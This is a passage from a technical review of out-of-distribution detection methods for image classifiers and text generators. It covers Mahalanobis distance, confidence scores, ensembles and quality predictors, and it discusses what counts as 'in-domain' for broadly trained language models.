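Features that contain the difference between in-distribution and OOD inputs may still not help, because MD also counts many irrelevant directions. When Li and colleagues used the OOD images themselves to choose how many main directions to keep, MD's AUROC rose by more than 0.10 on average across four classifiers. But the directions that worked best for one OOD set made detection worse on others, so an operator could not choose them in advance.

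Confidence scores can misclassify both in-domain and OOD inputs. Image classifiers are less confident about in-domain pictures that contain several labelled objects, and very confident about some OOD pictures. The only language test used BART, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The confidence threshold that accepted 95% of in-domain sentence pairs also accepted 95% to 96% of OOD pairs based on image captions, which is no better than guessing.

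Even a perfect estimate of the in-domain density would not be enough. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $x$ is OOD depends on the ratio $p(x\mid\text{OOD})/p_{\text{ID}}(x)$, and the density supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with in-domain points from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD points from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The exact in-domain density gives the same ranking as plain MD, $x^2$. With $\Phi$ as the standard normal distribution function, its AUROC is

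$$\Phi(\sqrt2)^2+\big(1-\Phi(\sqrt2)\big)^2\approx 0.86$$

Using $x$ itself as the score gives $\Phi(\sqrt2)\approx 0.92$. MD does worse because it also flags large negative values, which are rare in the in-domain data but even rarer in the OOD data.

### How far the critique applies to text generators

Li and colleagues' objection that RMD uses only in-domain data applies to the version for classifiers but not to Ren and colleagues' version for generators, which fits its second Gaussian to web text. If the background data in the example have mean 2 and variance 1, RMD is $x^2-(x-2)^2=4x-4$, which ranks points in the same order as $x$ and gives an AUROC of 0.92. With a background mean of −2, RMD is $-4x-4$ and the AUROC falls to 0.08. RMD can therefore come close to the right ratio, but only if the background resembles the OOD inputs.

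The same condition applies to classifiers trained on background data. In one test, Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the background data. It recognised bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. Similarly, in the text experiments, the logistic classifier recognised CNN articles almost perfectly when trained with web pages as background data, but was near chance on legal translations when trained with web sentences.

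Missing features are probably less of a problem in generators, because a translation model has to preserve most of a sentence's content, while a classifier can ignore everything that does not affect its few labels. MD's low score on CNN articles is due to irrelevant directions, since the logistic classifier succeeds with the same embeddings. Legal text could be a case of missing features, and training a classifier on legal text instead of web sentences could settle whether it is.

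The objection to confidence scores fully applies. The film-review summariser was less confident on familiar reviews than on BBC news, and a translator that copied French was confident for the wrong reason.

Li and colleagues' argument against ensembles is weaker. They argue that with unlimited in-domain data, uncertainty about the model's weights disappears, so ensemble members no longer disagree on OOD inputs. They demonstrate this with a single linear layer trained on fixed features, but a large network can have many sets of weights that agree on all in-domain text and differ elsewhere. In the 2023 comparison, the English-Russian ensemble had about ten times as much training data as the English-German one, yet its mutual information detected three of the four OOD sets slightly better. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because the target languages also differed.

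### Predicting harm instead of origin

The best reply to the critique is that most operators need to know whether the output will be bad, not where the input came from. Li and colleagues themselves say that for many services, handling mild shifts well is preferable to flagging them. On this view, the low scores on the law set are not a failure, since the model translates legal text better than in-domain text.

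Darrin and colleagues argue that a detector's score should track output quality in the same direction on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Fathullah and colleagues' proxy estimates output quality directly, as measured by BERTScore. Its largest version, trained only on talks, had rank correlations with BERTScore of 0.38 and 0.46 on two sets of talks and 0.39 to 0.45 on news and medical text, so its predictions held up under these shifts. Filtering an OOD set by the proxy's predictions raised the average quality of the remaining translations, while filtering by the translator's own entropy did not.

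This test was not possible on the Reddit comments or Kyoto articles, because their reference translations are in Japanese and T5 was translating into German. Most scores ranked the Kyoto articles as more familiar than the talks, but without a measure of translation quality, it is impossible to say whether that was a mistake.

Predicting harm requires quality labels, and the predictor can do worse on inputs unlike its training data, as the regression on token distances did on SAMSum. An operator may also have reasons to refuse a text that the model handles well, for example because a contract excludes medical documents. It therefore makes sense to use a quality predictor to accept or refuse familiar kinds of text, and a distance score to find requests unlike the predictor's training data.

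### Inputs the tests leave out

The main tests take each input whole from one dataset, but real documents can mix sources. Averaging makes such mixtures hard to detect. If only a tenth of the tokens shift in some direction, the average moves a tenth as far as it would if all of them shifted. Starting from the training mean, MD then increases by only a hundredth as much. Scoring a document in pieces avoids this but produces more false alarms. With 20 independent pieces and a 5% false alarm rate for each, 64% of normal documents would have at least one piece flagged. To keep the rate for whole documents at 5%, each piece would need a rate of about 0.26%.

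A Gaussian fitted to short texts can also give an unusual long document a small distance. An average over many tokens varies less than an average over few, so the Gaussian is too wide for long documents. If tokens were independent, the averages of 4,000-token documents would have an eighth of the variance of those of 500-token articles. Real tokens are not independent, which weakens the effect. An operator can check for it by comparing the scores of in-domain texts of different lengths.

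No test in the table follows a service over time. The closest is Fathullah and colleagues' pair of news sets from 2019 and 2020, on which the proxy's AUROC was 0.705 and 0.781. Two sets are too few to separate the effect of time from other differences in content. Gradual drift may never produce a clearly unusual request, so an operator should check individual requests and also compare each month's average score with a fixed reference.

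The language tests are also narrow, because their unfamiliar source languages are mostly large European ones. The smallest are Catalan and Afrikaans. Darrin and colleagues note that large language models typically train on around 100 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Hofmann and colleagues point out that background data may be scarce for a less widely spoken source language. For such a language, even the in-domain sample may be too small to fit a covariance matrix or set a threshold reliably.

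Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that results on specific datasets may be weak evidence of a general ability to detect OOD inputs, because most plausible OOD inputs remain untested.

### What "in-domain" means for a broadly trained model

It is clear what counts as in-domain for a translation model trained on one collection of sentence pairs, but not for a general-purpose language model. Under the formal definition, almost any ordinary text could be in-domain for such a model, so a detector would flag little except gibberish. Some kinds of text may also be common in pre-training but absent from instruction tuning, and it is unclear whether these are in-domain.

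When a developer keeps its training data secret, nobody outside can check whether the model has already seen the "OOD" texts, which makes the benchmarks uncertain. The effect of this exposure is hard to predict. It might make the texts look familiar and so harder to detect, as may have happened with German and BLOOMZ. Li and colleagues found the opposite with images. Their models pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the collection the OOD pictures came from, detected those pictures much better than the others, probably because they had learned features that distinguish the pictures from the in-domain classes.

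Lang and colleagues argue that OOD detection remains important for large language models because the world keeps changing after training ends. Text written after that point is new to the model but not necessarily unusual. Next month's football report will probably look much like last month's, and the model may summarise it just as well.

A more practical choice is to define "in-domain" by the requests a service has tested instead of the model's training data. The operator collects requests whose outputs people have found acceptable, fits the detector to them, and sets the threshold on further checked requests. An alarm then means that a request is unlike the tested ones. This requires no knowledge of the training data, although distance scores still need access to hidden states. An alarm does not show that the model will fail, and a new customer with ordinary documents could set off many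 of them. If people check a sample of the flagged outputs and find them acceptable, the operator can add those requests to the reference set. People should also check some unflagged outputs to find bad ones that the detector misses.
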